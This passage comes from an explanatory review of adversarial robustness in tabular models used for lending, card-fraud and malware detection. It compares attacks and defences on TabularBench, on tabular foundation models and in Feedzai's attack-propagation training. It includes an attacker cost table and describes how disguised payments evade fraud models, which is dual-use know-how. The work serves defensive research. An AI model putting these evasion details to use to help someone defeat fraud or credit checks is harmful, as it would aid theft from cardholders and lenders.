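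Ignoring the business rules makes models look more robust than they are if invalid records count as failed attacks, as in TabularBench's measure of robust accuracy. If a tester counts those records as successful attacks, ignoring the rules can make a model look weaker than it is.

Adversarial training was more effective with synthetic rows from at least one generation method than with real data alone in 16 of 20 combinations of network and dataset. Cutmix, the simplest method, was best in 7. It combines half the fields of one record with half the fields of another with the same label. On loan data, this could combine one borrower's loan amount with another's instalment, so many of the new rows would break the amortisation formula unless software repaired them. Cutmix's success is a further sign that training data does not always have to be valid.

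In TabularBench's malware tests, every network kept a robust accuracy of at least 93% with ordinary training alone. But the attack used, CAA, searches with MoEvA2 and changes features rather than real programs. Dyrmishi and colleagues had already found that resistance to MoEvA2's small changes is weak evidence of resistance to AIMED, which edits the programs themselves. Finding out whether these networks are safe would therefore require testing them on edited programs.

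### Models that use past loans as context

Developers train a tabular foundation model on a large number of artificial tables. A lender can then use the model without training it on the lender's own data. The lender gives it some past loans with their outcomes, known as the context, and the model uses them to predict the outcome of a new application.

*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* reports attacks on two such models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL. In these tests they could handle at most 10,000 rows of context, so the context was a small sample of more than a million Lending Club loans. Under CAA, robust accuracy was 8.5% for TabPFNv2 and 10.2% for TabICL, compared with 52.6% for STG with ordinary training. The attack assumed full knowledge of the model and its context, which few outsiders would have because the context consists of other customers' records.

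The researchers also used the foundation models as surrogates, which an attacker can set up with little data and no training. Adversarial examples built against these surrogates often worked on random forests and XGBoost, and to a lesser extent on other neural networks. Foundation models could therefore make it easier to attack even lenders that do not use them.

The defence changes the context without updating the model's weights. Suppose the context includes a borrower who defaulted on a loan of 10,000. An attack finds that the model would predict repayment if the loan were 9,900 with a matching instalment. The defender replaces the original row with the altered one, keeps the label "default" and repeats this with other rows. On Lending Club data, this raised robust accuracy from 9.9% to as much as 41.2%. Adversarial fine-tuning, which updates the weights, helped less.

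The researchers acknowledge that the defended models are weaker than adversarially trained conventional networks, citing 81.5% for STG, but TabularBench gives 12.1% for STG with adversarial training. They reused TabularBench's models, so the 81.5% may come from a version that also trained on synthetic rows. One such version, using rows from the generator CTGAN, catches 83.3% of defaulters when not under attack. But it would also reject about 58% of the borrowers who would repay, so if it is the source of the 81.5%, much of its robustness comes from how readily it rejects borrowers.

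The new context could have a similar effect on a foundation model. These tests again measure robust accuracy on only one class, so a model that predicted default more often would score higher. Before using the defence, a lender would need to check how many good borrowers the defended model rejects.

### Changing the payment instead of its features

Apart from AIMED and the text attacks, all the attacks in this section change the features that the model reads. But a card thief can change only the payment. *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (Melo, Bravo and colleagues, 2023) presents a training method that accounts for this limit, developed at Feedzai, a fraud detection company. The attack alters the raw fields of a payment, updates the features that depend on them and then runs the model.

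Many of these features summarise a card's recent history. Suppose a card's payments in the last hour total 1,200, including the current payment of 100. If the attack reduces the current payment to 50, the software reduces the total to 1,150. An attack that changes the features directly could instead raise the number of payments in the last 24 hours from 5 to 12, and somebody would then have to find a history with 12 payments in that period.

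Changing the time of a payment is harder to handle, because it changes which payments fall within the last hour or day. Recomputing the history for every attempt would be slow, so Melo and colleagues estimate the new values. For large groups, such as all payments to a busy shop in a month, they look up the average for the new time. For small groups, such as one card's payments in a day, they use a regression model. The estimates can be inconsistent, for example when the estimated count for the last hour exceeds the count for the last day. They removed the features with the poorest estimates, which did not significantly worsen the fraud model.

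They measure the attacker's effort on a scale of 0 to 100, with costs that draw on interviews with fraud experts:

| Change | Cost |
|---|---|
| Network details, such as the IP address | 3 |
| Location | 4 |
| Time | Up to 18 |
| Amount | Up to 26 |
| New card number, same card details | 33 |
| Completely different card | 49 |

The data contained about 34 million online payments, 1.2% of them fraudulent. The model was a set of boosted trees, and the researchers tested it on the last six weeks of data. In each round of training, the software attacked 5% of the fraudulent payments, kept their label as fraud and added more trees to the model. Training stopped when performance on separately attacked data no longer improved.

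The original model caught 58% of fraud while wrongly flagging 1% of legitimate payments. Melo and colleagues measured performance by the area under the ROC curve up to a 1% false-alarm rate, because a company can investigate only a limited number of alerts. Under moderate attacks, the original model's performance fell by about 30%, and under the strongest attacks it was no better than guessing. The retrained models largely avoided these losses but did 4% to 7% worse on ordinary payments.

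Whether retraining is worthwhile depends on how often fraudsters adapt. As a rough guide, if the original model does 30% worse on disguised fraud and the retrained one does 7% worse on all fraud, retraining is better overall once about 23% of fraud is disguised. If the retrained model does only 4% worse, the figure is about 13%. The true break-even points are probably higher, because the retrained model also does somewhat worse when fraudsters attack it.

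Training against the strongest attacks did not always produce the best model. A model trained with an attack budget of 30, too small to change cards, withstood small attacks better than models trained with larger budgets. If stolen cards are expensive and thieves rarely switch them, the smaller budget may be the better choice. The tests used the researchers' own attacks on private data, so they don't show how well the models would withstand a different kind of search.

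### Computing time

CoEvA2 takes 24 days for 4,000 requests, so ten rounds of adversarial training at that speed would take eight months. Stopping each search after 200 generations instead of 10,000 would cut the total to about five days.

AIMED took about 19 hours of computing to produce 1,500 malware examples, while PGD took 3 seconds. For card fraud, attacks that changed the time of a payment took four times as long as those that did not, even with estimated features. Melo and colleagues therefore left time changes out of most of their comparisons and included them in training at only two budgets.

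Adversarial training takes much more computing than ordinary training, even with fast attacks. Dyrmishi and colleagues cite an estimate of 8 to 10 times as much for a neural network. Adversarial fine-tuning reduces the computing needed by training the network normally at first and using adversarial examples only in the later rounds. Dyrmishi and colleagues trained their text models this way, with one ordinary round and four adversarial ones. Accuracy on unaltered film reviews fell from 83.7% to 80.5% with TextFooler's examples, but only to 83.4% with the misspelled ones, which gave less protection.
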